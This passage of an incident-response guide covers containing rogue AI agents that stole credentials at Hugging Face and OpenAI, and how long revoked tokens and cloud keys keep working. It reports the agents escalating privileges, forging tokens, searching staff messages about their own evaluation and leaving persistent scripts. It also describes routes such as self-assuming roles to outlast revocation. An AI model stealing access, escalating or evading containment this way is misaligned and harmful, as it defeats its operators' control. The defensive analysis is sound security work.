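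### Tracing what each credential leads to

Even a perfect search finds only what the agent left evidence of obtaining. The responder also needs to know what the agent could have obtained with it. One way to work this out is to draw a graph whose nodes are credentials, accounts and machines. An arrow from one node to another means "could be used to obtain". The procedure has five steps:

1. List everything the agent surely held: the access its operator granted, the credentials in its transcripts and files, and the accounts and machines it controlled.
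2. Pick an item on the list and find everything that someone holding it could have read, logged in to, created or signed since the agent obtained it.
3. Add anything new to the list, with an arrow from the item that leads to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every item has had its turn and nothing new appears.
5. Mark each item as seen in use or merely reachable.

If S₀ is the starting list, each pass produces Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ {v : u → v for some u in Sₙ}. The tracing ends when a pass adds nothing new (Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ), which must happen eventually because an organisation has finitely many accounts, machines and credentials.

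A responder can draw most of the arrows from permission records. At Hugging Face, the agents queried the cluster to find out what each stolen identity was allowed to do, and a responder can run the same query. But permission records do not show arrows that depend on unknown flaws. According to its permissions, OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential could only read packages, but the agents used it to obtain an administrator token. A responder could draw that arrow only from evidence of what the agents did.

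Some arrows start from two items that the agent needs together. Hugging Face protected its code repositories at the network level, so the agents used both a repository key and the VPN key to download the code. A responder compiling the list should draw such an arrow as soon as the agent has one of the two items, because the theft of the other may not have been discovered yet. Removing either item closes the route.

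The example below simplifies the main route through Hugging Face's systems. It draws on *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells identity-security software, and on the accounts by Hatagale and OpenAI. It starts from a single production worker, a program that processes datasets.

| Item | Obtained through | Seen in use | Merely reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production worker | Starting point | Agents ran commands on it | Any other secret in its settings |
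| Internal database | Password in the worker's settings | Agents read data | Whatever else the password allowed |
| Node credentials, which identify the worker's host machine | The worker | Agents logged in to the cluster as the machine | Tokens for other software in the cluster |
| Storage-driver tokens, valid for 24 hours | Node credentials | Agents took control of the host machine | New pods anywhere in the cluster |
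| Cluster secrets | Storage-driver tokens and control of the machine | Agents read one object holding 136 keys | Everything those keys opened |
| VPN key | Cluster secrets | Agents enrolled devices | More devices for as long as the key worked |
| Connector credential | Cluster secrets | Administrator rights on two clusters within one second | The same rights wherever the credential had them |
| Other clusters | Connector credential | Agents reached most of them | The rest, and the secrets in all of them |
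| Signing key | Cluster secrets | Agents forged tokens | A token for any identity that the key could vouch for |
| Users' private storage | Signing key | Agents downloaded a 731 MB file | Other users' private files |

Starting from the worker, the first pass adds the database and the node credentials. The second adds the storage-driver tokens, and the third adds the cluster secrets. The fourth adds the VPN key, connector credential and signing key, and the fifth adds the other clusters and users' storage. If the sixth pass, which checks the secrets in those clusters and the users' files, adds nothing new, the tracing is finished.

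The two right-hand columns lead to very different amounts of work. According to Delinea, the rest of the campaign relied on two of the 136 keys, the VPN key and the connector credential. A responder who replaced only those two would leave 134 exposed keys in place. The agents had read all 136 in a single operation, so the lack of recorded use is weak evidence that they didn't keep copies.

A refused request is also weak evidence that a credential can't be used to reach something. OpenAI reports that one agent tried to read the cluster's secrets with a machine's node credentials, and the cluster refused. Other agents with the same kind of credential read the secrets by first creating tokens for the storage driver. If a responder had seen the refusal in a log and deleted the arrow from the node credentials to the secrets, the graph would not have included the path to the 136 keys.

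Which access was "seen in use" also depends on whose records the responder has. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's chronology, writes that the forged tokens were observed reading only the agents' own private datasets, but according to OpenAI, agents used a forged token to download the 731 MB file from a user's account. It is therefore safer to revoke any powerful access the agent could reach, whether or not it was seen in use. Hugging Face's precautionary rotation came close to this.

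### The order of cutting

The arrows also show what to cut first. If the agent can use one credential to make another, revoking the second achieves little until the first is gone. Signing keys therefore come before the tokens they can sign, and accounts that can create other accounts or grant permissions come before the accounts they control. But revoking the source does not always end the access that came from it. In the example, the storage-driver tokens could outlast the node credentials by up to 24 hours, so they need to be handled separately.

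Sometimes the arrows form a loop, so no item comes first. An administrator of OpenAI's Artifactory server could install a plugin that ran commands on the server. Agents that could run commands there could read the server's signing key and use it to make a new administrator token. If the responder removes only the administrator access, the ability to run commands or the signing key, the agents can use the other two to get it back. The responder has to remove all three together or first cut the agents off from the server, as OpenAI did in both clean-ups.

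If a team writes a replacement signing key to a store that the agent can still read, the agent gets the key as soon as the service does. OpenAI faced this risk on 19 July, after agents had got into its secret store. At Hugging Face, anyone with the connector credential could have administered the clusters where the replacement credential might be kept. In such a case, the team should disable the old credential first, accept that some software will stop working, and issue the new one only after closing the store to the agent.

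For the Hugging Face example, this gives the following order:

1. Isolate the worker and its host machine, and block the agents' other routes into the cluster.
2. Disable the connector credential and retire the signing key.
3. Revoke the VPN key and disconnect the devices enrolled with it.
4. Invalidate the storage-driver tokens, or keep them blocked until they expire.
5. Create replacements on a clean machine, put them in a store the agents never reached, and work through the rest of the 136 keys and the database password.

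The team also needs to discuss this work somewhere the agent can't read. The agents held tokens for Hugging Face's staff messaging system, and Swarm traces found that they had searched its messages for information about their evaluation. If a responder had posted the revocation plan or a new password there, the agents could have read it.

### One at a time or all together

Teams can switch to each new credential as soon as it is ready, or prepare all the replacements and switch over at once. Suppose a team has 40 credentials to replace and each takes 15 minutes, so the work takes ten hours. If the team switches to each replacement as soon as it is ready, the old credentials keep working for a combined 205 hours. If it waits until the end to switch, all 40 keep working for the full ten hours, or 400 hours in total.

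Replacing the credentials one at a time therefore halves the exposure in this invented case, provided the agent cannot use a remaining credential to get back one it has lost. If the last of the 40 belongs to an administrator who can read the other 39 replacements, the agent effectively keeps all its access for ten hours. Replacing the administrator's credential first removes the agent's ability to read the replacements after 15 minutes. A simultaneous switch is necessary mainly for loops, and the team can replace the other credentials in the order of the arrows.

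The other argument for revoking all access at once is that an intruder who notices one loss may use its remaining access to make itself harder to remove. Agents do notice lost access, and they may tell one another, as the message about the invalid Hugging Face token shows. Yet the agents that Wijk and colleagues quote did not respond by attacking harder, and one did not realise that anyone had locked it out. These few examples come from a day when most of the agents had already stopped, so they are a poor guide to what an agent would do mid-attack.

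### Cutting at once or watching first

Responders sometimes leave an intruder's access open for a while to learn what else the intruder controls. This can be worthwhile against a human, because a hurried response may close one account and miss three others. An agent's operator has less reason to wait, because the transcripts already record much of what watching would reveal, and the operator can pause the software that carries out the agent's commands while keeping its files and memory intact for study. Pausing the agent does not stop programs it has started elsewhere, such as a script the agents left on Hugging Face's workers that checked for new commands every five seconds.

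A victim without the transcripts has more to learn from watching the agents before revoking their access, but even a short delay can be harmful. At OpenAI, agents read 956 secrets within hours of the alert. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the run continue also prolonged the agents' access, though it was not a deliberate attempt to gather intelligence.

A victim that chooses to watch the agent should first prepare a network block it can apply within minutes, and set a time to apply it regardless of what the victim has learned by then. Deciding beforehand who can give the order also helps. OpenAI's new response plan specifies who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service.

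### Outage against exposure

Revoking an important credential can do damage of its own. Delinea describes replacing signing keys as a disruptive change across a whole organisation, and says that teams put it off for this reason. A rough calculation can show whether waiting is sensible. If p is the chance in any hour that the agent does serious harm with the credential, D is the cost of that harm, and T is the number of hours the team would wait, the expected cost of waiting is

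D × (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)

Suppose that retiring a signing key immediately would cost $50,000 in lost service, while waiting 12 hours to do it overnight would cost $5,000. Waiting saves $45,000. If misuse of the key would cost $2 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is below about 0.19% per hour, or roughly one in 530. Few teams could be confident that the risk was that low while an agent with the key was still running.

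Estimating p is harder than estimating D. Past behaviour is a limited guide to p, because the agents at Hugging Face used some stolen credentials within minutes and left others unused for more than a day. The estimate of D is easier to improve, because the graph shows what each credential leads to. The graph may also show a less disruptive way to cut off access. If a network block can separate the agents from every service that accepts the key, the team can apply it at once and replace the key overnight, as long as nobody outside the block has a copy.

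### Copying evidence before deleting it

Revoking a credential usually leaves the evidence intact, but deleting accounts, files and machines can destroy it. In its second clean-up, OpenAI saved the agents' files at Organization 1 before having them removed from public view. If it had only asked for the files to be deleted, it might not have connected its investigation with Hugging Face's.

Some evidence disappears without anyone deleting it. The agents ran the VPN program at Hugging Face with settings that kept a device's identity in memory and sent no logs to the program's maker. Switching off such a machine would erase that identity, so a responder should disconnect it from the network and copy its memory before shutting it down. Short-lived containers need to be copied even sooner. Agents may also tamper with evidence. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the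 board, but found no case in which one succeeded.

The team can revoke the credential or disable the account immediately, save the logs and files, and delete the account afterwards, so no credential has to keep working while somebody makes copies. The saved material needs protection because it may contain every secret the agent stole. An evidence folder that agents could read would be as useful to them as the cache where they found OpenAI's signing key.

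## How long a revoked token goes on working

Once the team starts revoking, some credentials stop working within seconds, while others can keep working for up to a day. Services that check tokens locally may never be notified of the revocation, and those that look tokens up may use a saved result. The revocation may also take time to reach all of the issuer's servers, and the agent may be using an open session or a running job that it does not affect.

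### Tokens checked locally

A service that checks only a token's signature and contents accepts a revoked token until it expires. Microsoft Entra ID, the login system behind Microsoft's cloud services, mostly works this way. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (ERNW, Insinuator, 2026) gives the example of an administrator who suspects an attack, disables the user's account and revokes its refresh tokens. An access token the attacker already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

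Kumar (2026), in *Access token invalidation after logout*, describes the same problem with Keycloak, a widely used login server. Kumar's team logged in, copied the access token and logged out. The token still gave access to the company's internal services for the rest of its ten-minute lifetime. A forum reply explained that logging out ends the session and invalidates the refresh token, but Keycloak keeps no record of the access tokens it has issued, so it can't revoke them.

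Responders should plan for the full lifetime of an access token. An agent with a refresh token can request a new access token every minute, so it may always hold one that is nearly new.

### Cached answers

Looking up tokens shortens the delay only if the service does it often enough. Red Hat's *Understanding token invalidation delay after logout in OpenShift* says that a token for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, can work for a few seconds to two minutes after the user logs out. The delay, which Red Hat describes as intentional, occurs because the server that receives requests saves the results of earlier lookups to run faster and reduce network traffic. Red Hat also says that deleting a token by command invalidates it immediately, but doesn't explain why saved results wouldn't matter in that case, so it would be safer to allow two minutes there too.

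Richer's lookup standard forbids a service to keep an answer beyond the token's expiry time if the answer includes one, but sets no shorter limit. It suggests that highly sensitive environments switch caching off. For a service that looks tokens up, the longest possible delay is

longest delay = the smaller of (remaining token lifetime) and (spread time + cache time)

Spread time is how long a revocation takes to reach the issuer's own servers. If that takes 3 seconds and the service caches answers for 120 seconds, a token with an hour left can work for 123 seconds after the responder revokes it.

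### Changes that spread slowly

A large issuer keeps copies of its records on many servers, and a deletion does not reach all of them at once. Engineers call this eventual consistency. The revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues allows for this delay and asks implementers to keep it short, but sets no maximum. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns customers about similar delays in AWS's permission system and advises them to verify that a change has spread before they depend on it.

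The security company Aikido measured this delay for Google API keys and published the results in May 2026. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials over two days. In each trial, the researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The median delay was about 16 minutes, with a range from nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes.

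The share of requests that succeeded did not fall steadily. One minute after deletion, it was 79% in one trial and 5% in another. Even 5% is enough for an attacker who keeps trying, because at four requests a second, one succeeds every five seconds on average. Leon notes that a higher request rate might reveal a longer delay, so the maximum may be longer than 23 minutes.

In five further trials, the researchers sent requests from the eastern United States, western Europe and South-East Asia at the same time. Over the whole delay, the median success rate was 22% from South-East Asia and about 49% from the other two regions. Leon, working from outside Google, could not establish why the rates differed. A responder who tests a deleted key a few times from one place can easily conclude, wrongly, that it has stopped working. If each request independently has a 22% chance of succeeding, five in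 a row will all fail 29% of the time.

Google's console doesn't reliably show when a deleted key stops working either. It removes the key from view and displays a message that the key no longer works. It also groups refused requests made with any deleted key under one label, so a refused request could come from the agent or from a forgotten program with an older key. A successful request under the deleted key's own name shows that the key still works. Leon recommends treating deletion as taking 30 minutes and watching for such requests during that time.

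Other credentials stop working much sooner. Aikido found delays of about one minute for a newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model, and about five seconds for service account keys. Leon also cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that AWS access keys kept working for four seconds after deletion, which was long enough to use one to create new credentials.

The median delay for ordinary Google API keys was nearly 200 times the delay for Google's service account keys. Leon takes this as a sign that Google could fix the problem. It does show that Google can revoke keys faster on a large scale, though changing an old system that many customers depend on may be harder than building a new one.

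Google at first closed the report as infeasible to fix and described the delay as "working as intended", according to Enterprise DNA's *Google API Keys Active 23 Minutes After Deletion* (2026). On 22 May 2026 Google reopened the report and gave it the highest priority, but neither Google nor Aikido appears to have announced a fix by early December. According to a notice from Google, the Gemini API was to refuse unrestricted keys from 19 June. That limits what some stolen keys can reach, but it does not shorten the delay after deletion.

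A deleted Google Cloud API key can also be restored for up to 30 days with the command documented in *gcloud services api-keys undelete*. If the agent had administrator rights in the account, the responder should remove them before deleting the key and later check that the key is still deleted.

### Sessions and jobs already under way

Some services check a credential only when a session starts. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) gives examples from an essay by Michał Piszczek. If a service checks the token only when it opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can keep sending messages, the agent can go on sending commands after the responder has revoked the token. A large data export that the agent has already queued may also still run, because the program that carries it out may use its own credentials and never check the agent's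 token.

A connection or job started with a token may continue after the token expires, so shorter token lifetimes don't solve the problem. Somebody has to close the connection or cancel the job. A presigned URL, a link that lets anyone who has it download a file for a limited time without logging in, may also keep working after the token expires.

A person or agent working in an open document can also keep access after it is revoked. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, when several users are editing an Office document together, a change of access policy may not remove a user until they close the document or the application. If the organisation restricts access by network address, the user loses access within one hour, and administrators can reduce that limit to 15 minutes or less.

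### The cost of asking more often

An organisation can shorten the time a revoked token goes on working by issuing shorter-lived tokens or by having services check tokens with the issuer, but both increase the load on the issuer. If 10,000 programs each send one request a second to a service that checks the token on every request, the issuer has to handle 10,000 checks a second.

| Arrangement | Requests to the issuer per second | Longest revocation delay |
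|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, checked locally | About 3 | 1 hour |
| Five-minute tokens, checked locally | About 33 | 5 minutes |
| One-minute tokens, checked locally | About 167 | 1 minute |
| Lookup, with answers cached for one minute | About 167 | 1 minute, plus spread time |
| Lookup on every request | 10,000 | Spread time only |

In this invented case, one-minute tokens and a one-minute cache create about the same load and give almost the same protection. With many services, the cache option creates more load because each service keeps its own cache. If every program used 20 services each minute, the cached lookups would rise to about 3,300 a second. Kumar hesitated to adopt lookups because the company had many small services behind Keycloak.

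Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for Entra tokens and gave them up as a general solution. It says they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use "without eliminating risks". It has not adopted the standard lookup either. According to Insinuator, the company reasoned that an extra request to the issuer for every call would be too expensive and would not scale.

Lookups also make every service depend on the issuer. If the issuer is unreachable, a service must either turn away legitimate users or accept tokens it can't check. If it accepts them, an intruder might be able to keep using a revoked token by overloading the issuer.

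According to WorkOS, which sells login software, most teams give tokens short lifetimes and refuse the next refresh when they want to end access. This doesn't work for long-lived API keys, which have no refresh step. Digital Matters' *OpenAI API Key Expiration* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI began letting customers set expiry dates and a maximum lifetime for its keys, so that a stolen key works only for a limited time, even if nobody notices the theft.

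### What a revocation request leaves undone

An application sends its request to revoke a token to the issuer, but not to the services that accept the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledged that if services check tokens locally, immediate revocation needs some further exchange between the services and the issuer. They left that exchange to implementers, and in 2013 no standard for it existed.

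The standard also forbids an application from using a token once its revocation is confirmed. This rule prevents errors in well-behaved software, but it can't stop an agent with a stolen copy. Two of the standard's error messages are more useful to a responder. One means the issuer cannot revoke that type of token. The other, "service unavailable", means the token should be treated as still valid and the application may try again later. A script that sends hundreds of revocation requests should record these responses, or the team may mark credentials as revoked when they still work.

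The standard is also poorly suited to an agent that may hold dozens of tokens, because it revokes them one at a time. The IETF draft *Global Token Revocation* (2026) describes a single request that names a user and starts revoking all of that user's tokens. Services that check tokens locally would still need to be notified of the revocation. Insinuator notes that Entra does not offer the standard revocation endpoint, so its administrators use Microsoft's own commands.

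### Deny lists and new signing keys

A deny list contains tokens that the issuer has revoked but that have not yet expired. A service checks each incoming token against the list. The issuer can remove an entry once the token expires, so short token lifetimes keep the list small.

A service can check each request against a list of revoked tokens without querying a central database. The documentation for Legant, a software project, describes a service that downloads a signed copy of the list at regular intervals and checks tokens against it in memory. This avoids the problem WorkOS raises, that checking a list on every request brings back the database lookups that teams adopted signed tokens to avoid. The longest delay is the interval between downloads plus up to five seconds of caching at the issuer. If the service downloaded the list every five seconds, a revoked token would stop working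 within about ten seconds. In the example of 10,000 programs with one-hour tokens, the issuer would handle about 3 requests a second, including requests for new tokens, compared with 167 or more with lookups.

The saving depends on knowing which tokens to list. An issuer that keeps no record of its access tokens, like Keycloak, cannot list them by number and would need a broader rule, such as refusing every token issued to a certain user before a certain time. Every service also has to support the list. Insinuator mentions a proposed standard format that lapsed without adoption, so organisations can't assume that other companies' services will read their lists.

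A deny list is no use against forged tokens, because someone with the signing key can put a new number on each one. A lookup can catch them if the issuer compares the token with its own records. Legant's live lookup rejects any number the issuer does not recognise. But Richer's standard also lets the issuer answer a lookup by checking the token's signature, which a forged token would pass.

Changing the signing key is the surest remedy for forged tokens, but it doesn't take effect everywhere at once. Services usually save a copy of the issuer's public keys to avoid fetching them for every request. If a service fetches them once a day, it may accept forged tokens for up to a day after the issuer withdraws the key. A responder who can restart the service or clear its saved keys doesn't have to wait.

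### Signals between services

The issuer can tell services when something changes instead of waiting for them to ask. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such messages between organisations. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for events such as the end of a session or a change of password. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards, approved final versions of both in September 2025. *OpenID CAEP 1.0* covers "human or robotic users", so its messages can also refer to an agent's account.

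When a company's login provider ends an agent's session, it sends a signed message to each subscribed service. The service verifies the signature, identifies the user and ends its own session. Services that have not subscribed beforehand receive no message, so an organisation can't set this up during an incident with a service it has never connected.

A product can follow the standard and still be slow, because the standard sets no time limit for delivering a message or acting on it. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft from July, sets out only the minimum that products must support to work together. Senders may push messages to a service, or the service may poll for them, which is the default if it doesn't choose. With polling, the interval becomes part of the revocation delay. Lane makes a similar point about planned German government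 systems that poll for policy changes, and argues that their designers should treat the interval as a security setting.

The draft also requires products to support at least one of three uses: ending sessions, reporting changed credentials, or reporting whether a device meets security rules. A product could therefore comply without ending a session in response to a message, so a buyer needs to ask which messages the product acts on and how quickly.

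### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Some of Microsoft's own services use continuous access evaluation (CAE), a system based on CAEP. When an administrator disables a user or revokes the user's refresh tokens, Entra notifies those services. The next time the user's program presents an access token, the service finds the notice and refuses the token, even if it has not expired. The program then has to return to Entra, which checks the user again.

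Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. ERNW tested four services, measuring each combination of service and event three times and checking every ten seconds whether the token still worked. According to Insinuator, most tokens for SharePoint Online and Teams stopped working within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online, which handles email, frequently took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, which programs use to reach many Microsoft services, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Three measurements are too few for precise estimates, but all these delays are much shorter than those of ordinary Entra tokens.

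The main weakness of CAE is that few services seem to support it. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found signs of CAE support in 33 of them, or about 4.5%. The 33 did not include Azure Resource Manager, which controls Microsoft's cloud machines, or Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets. An agent that has broken into a cloud account is likely to want access to both. Coverage has improved in some places, including Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and building code. Microsoft announced support there in August 2025, and Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, later said that all customers would have it by mid-December.

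Even a supported service may receive a token without CAE protection, because the program requesting the token chooses its type. Unless Microsoft has tied a stolen refresh token to a particular device, an agent can use it to request an ordinary access token, which CAE notices do not affect. Disabling the account may still help. Insinuator cites tests by Fabian Bader in which Microsoft Graph sometimes refused ordinary tokens after an administrator deleted or disabled the user's account. Bader made only one series of measurements, which is too little for a responder to rely on.

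Tokens with CAE protection can also last up to 28 hours, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for ordinary ones. Microsoft argues that a long lifetime does no harm when an event can end the token early. That holds only if somebody notices the theft and triggers an event that the service recognises. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 services issued the longer tokens. An administrator can bring the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must log in again, whatever the interval.

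The delay also depends on what an administrator changes. Microsoft says that removing a user from a group, or changing the rules about who may log in and from where, can take up to a day to take effect, although it has cut the delay for some rule changes to two hours. It advises administrators who need a faster result to revoke the user's sessions as well. Continuous access evaluation (CAE) does not support guest accounts, which organisations often give to outside partners, so an agent using one may keep its access until its token expires.

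Rules based on network addresses were the fastest in ERNW's tests, with no measurable delay in any run. If such a rule is already in place, a token copied to an outside machine fails at once. Creating the rule during an incident is much less useful, because it may take hours to reach the services. Such a rule also doesn't stop an agent working inside the permitted network.

Mistakes can also be slow to reverse. According to Microsoft, if a responder disables the wrong account and immediately enables it again, SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account as enabled, and Exchange Online typically takes 35 to 40 minutes.

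### The delays compared

"Documented" figures in this table come from a provider's own statements, and "measured" ones from outside tests.

| Credential or access | Responder's action | How long it can still work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | Delete the key | About 4 seconds | Measured by Agavriloae, as cited by Leon |
| Google service account key | Delete the key | About 5 seconds | Measured, Leon |
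| Newer Gemini API key | Delete the key | About 1 minute | Measured, Leon |
| Google API key | Delete the key | About 8 to 23 minutes; median 16 | Measured, Leon |
| OpenShift token | Log the user out | A few seconds to 2 minutes | Documented, Red Hat |
| Keycloak access token | Log the user out | 10 minutes in one company's system | Measured, Kumar |
| Entra access token without CAE | Revoke the refresh tokens | Until expiry, 1 hour by default | Documented, Microsoft |
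| Entra token with CAE, SharePoint Online or Teams | Revoke the refresh tokens | Usually 10 to 40 seconds | Measured, Insinuator |
| Entra token with CAE, Exchange Online | Revoke the refresh tokens | Often up to 5 minutes | Measured, Insinuator |
| Entra token with CAE, any supported service | Revoke the refresh tokens | Up to 15 minutes | Documented, Microsoft |
| Access through an Entra group | Remove the user from the group | Up to a day | Documented, Microsoft |

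The measured figures come from small numbers of trials, and the providers may have changed their systems since. In its documentation, Microsoft warns customers that they may see a delay of 15 minutes, but it does not guarantee that every token will stop working by then.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes a standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of its discovery. "Dying" allows for credentials that keep working for a while after they are revoked. A team could delete a Google API key ten seconds after finding it, and the key might still work for another 20 minutes.

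### What an agent can do during the delay

The attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how much can happen during these delays. The company recovered 7,677 actions for 11 July 2026, an average of about 5.3 a minute.

| Revocation delay | Actions at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.4 |
| 16 minutes | 85 |
| 1 hour | 320 |

The rate is a daily average, and the agents were far more active at some times than at others. It also combines the work of many agents using many credentials, so revoking one token would have blocked some of these actions but not all. On the other hand, Hugging Face may not have recovered every action.

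An agent can take many actions before a revoked token stops working. Lane reports Piszczek's suggestion that organisations estimate the potential harm by multiplying the revocation delay by the rate at which a service accepts actions and the average irreversible harm per action. At 100 actions a second, a 15-minute token allows up to 90,000 actions. Limiting requests per minute would reduce the damage even if the organisation could not shorten the delay.

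Counting actions can make a short delay look safer than it is. At the average rate in the table, an agent would usually take no action during a four-second delay. But an agent that is busy at that moment needs only one successful request to create a new credential, which may keep working after the old one stops. After the delay, the responder therefore needs to search the issuer's log for anything the agent created with the old credential during that time.

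### Binding a token to its holder

A different approach is to make stolen copies useless from the start. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to tie a token to a secret key that only its rightful holder should have. It works as follows:

1. The program creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and proves to the issuer that it holds the private key.
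2. The issuer ties the new token to the public key.
3. For each request, the program signs a short proof with the private key. The proof covers the address of the request, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the proof against the public key, and refuses the request if they do not match.

An agent that found such a token in a log or on a message board couldn't use it without the private key. This would have helped at Hugging Face, where agents passed stolen credentials to one another. But if the private key is in a file next to the token, the agent can take both.

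Storing the private key in hardware that never releases it prevents this kind of theft, but an agent running commands on the same machine can still have the hardware sign proofs, as the legitimate program does. The agent may also prepare proofs with future dates and send them later from another computer. Fett and colleagues describe a defence in which the service supplies an unpredictable value that each proof must include. The agent then needs continued access to the machine to obtain new proofs, so isolating the machine makes the token unusable elsewhere.

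The agent may also be able to get around the binding by obtaining a new token, tied to its own key pair, while it controls the program. That token would work from any computer, so a responder who isolates the machine still has to revoke the tokens the issuer gave out while the agent was on it.

Binding also does not help when an operator wants to withdraw access that it deliberately granted, because the agent is the rightful holder of the token and its proofs are genuine. If the service checks only the signatures and the expiry time, it will keep accepting the agent's requests until the token expires, even after the operator has disabled the agent's account.

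## Cutting off cloud keys, roles and temporary credentials

AWS and Google Cloud check permissions on each request, so even if a token can't be revoked, an administrator can make it useless by denying every action it could be used for. The denial has to cover every credential the agent derived and be set where the agent can't remove it.

### AWS access keys

In AWS, a user is a lasting identity inside a customer's account. A program acting as that user signs its requests with an access key, which works until someone deactivates or deletes it. According to AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys*, an administrator can reactivate a deactivated key, but nobody can recover a deleted one. Deactivating a key first therefore lets responders restore it if they turned off the wrong one. A key that the agent did steal should stay off, since AWS strongly recommends replacing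 a compromised key instead of reactivating it.

Each user can have only two keys. If both places are taken, the team must delete one before it can create a replacement.

### Sessions that outlast the key

An agent may already have exchanged the key for temporary credentials. *Investigating Persistence Mechanisms in AWS*, a guide from the security company Rapid7, warns that these keep working after an administrator disables or deletes the key. To stop them, the responder has to know where their permissions come from. If the agent requested the credentials for the user itself, they depend on the user's permissions, and a policy denying that user all actions stops them. If the agent used the key to assume a role, the credentials depend on the role's permissions, so the policy has to be attached to the role.

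The denial must stay in place until the last credential expires, because removing it earlier would restore the agent's access. The lifetimes below come from AWS's documentation, including *Methods to assume a role*, except the six-hour figure, which is from Rich Mogull.

| Temporary credential | Default lifetime | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by a user for itself | 12 hours | 36 hours |
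| Session in a role | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, depending on the role's settings |
| Session in a role entered from another role | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Credential that a virtual machine receives for its role | About 6 hours | The role's own maximum does not apply |

An agent can sometimes get around the one-hour limit in the third row. Every role has a trust policy, which lists who may assume it, and the list may include the role itself. An agent in such a role can start a new session before the old one ends, and repeat this every hour.

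### Denying sessions by the time they began

AWS has a button for ending every session in a role. It attaches a policy that denies all actions to sessions whose credentials were issued before a cut-off time. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that start before the policy has taken effect everywhere. Sessions that start after the cut-off work normally, so legitimate users can log in again, but so can the agent if it is still able to assume the role.

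The cut-off therefore has to fall after the team has closed that way in. AWS re:Post's *Credential Cleanup Procedure*, from AWS's community support site, gives the steps for a stolen user key:

1. Deny the user the actions that manage credentials or enter roles.
2. Deny all sessions issued before the present moment.
3. Wait for both policies to spread, and check the logs for unexpected activity.
4. Replace the compromised credentials and any recently created ones.
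5. Remove the first denial, then remove the second 36 hours after applying it.

The procedure leaves the stolen key working until step 4. The first policy blocks credential management but not, for example, reading files. The second doesn't affect the key, because it depends on issue time, which only temporary credentials have. The first policy also doesn't stop the user from requesting temporary credentials. An agent that did so between steps 2 and 4 would have a session newer than the cut-off, and that session could keep working after the key stops. A responder can close both gaps by deactivating the key first and then setting the cut-off. The published policy also misspells one of the actions it is meant to block, the deletion of a virtual login device, so a team should correct and test its copy before an incident.

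Explicitly denying access is safer than just removing permissions. Some AWS resources, such as storage buckets, have their own policies that can grant access directly. According to AWS, such a grant still works after an administrator removes the matching permission from the user or role, but an explicit denial on the user or role overrides it.

The responder can also deny a single session without affecting others in the same role. AWS's source identity is a better way to identify the session than its name, which can change when one role enters another. Once a session has a source identity, nobody can change it, and it carries over into every further role. An operator could give each agent run its own source identity at launch and require one in the trust policies of its roles. A responder could then block one run in every role it had reached without stopping the rest. This works only for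 access that the agent derived from its own starting credential. A session stolen from another program would have that program's source identity or none.

### What the denial breaks

Legitimate programs may not recover by themselves after losing their sessions in a role. *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things* (Mogull, 2023) describes how this affected a small test program running on an AWS virtual machine. Such a machine gets its role's credentials from a local metadata service, which replaces them shortly before they expire.

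Denying the role all permissions stopped both the agent and the program. Revoking only the current sessions should have let the program continue with new credentials, but the revocation did not reach the metadata service, which kept supplying the revoked ones. Mogull then gave the machine a new role and blocked the old one. The program still failed, because it kept the old credentials in memory and would not request new ones until 15 minutes before the old ones expired. With typical settings, such an outage can last up to about six hours.

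The fourth option worked. Mogull routed the program's requests through a private connection to the storage service and added a rule that refused the role's credentials when they were used from outside the company's virtual network. The stolen copy of the credentials stopped working, but the program kept running. However, the connection takes time to set up, and the rule doesn't stop an agent that controls another machine on the same network, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

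If the team has to revoke the sessions, it can shorten the outage by making the machine fetch new credentials. Uptycs, another security company, says one way is to stop and start the machine, and that a reboot is not enough. The responder should copy the machine's memory before stopping it. AWS's command-line tool also keeps credentials until they expire, so staff who use it may have to delete its saved copies before they can work again.

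### Denying access from above the account

An intruder with administrator rights may reverse changes made inside the account before they take effect, so denying permissions from outside the account is a stronger first step. Companies that use AWS often group many accounts into an organisation run from one management account. A service control policy, set at the organisation level, limits what anyone in the accounts below can do. If the policy forbids an action, an administrator of the affected account can't restore the permission.

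Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* supports this order. A researcher gave an automated test program administrator rights in an account and tried nearly a dozen ways to remove them. The standard changes inside the account all failed to contain the program, but the organisation-level denial worked. The researcher had worked with the program's creator to make it harder to contain, so this was a difficult case. Sonrai also sells a product built on organisation-level denials. A denial inside the account would be enough against an agent with only a stolen read-only key, because the agent couldn't undo it.

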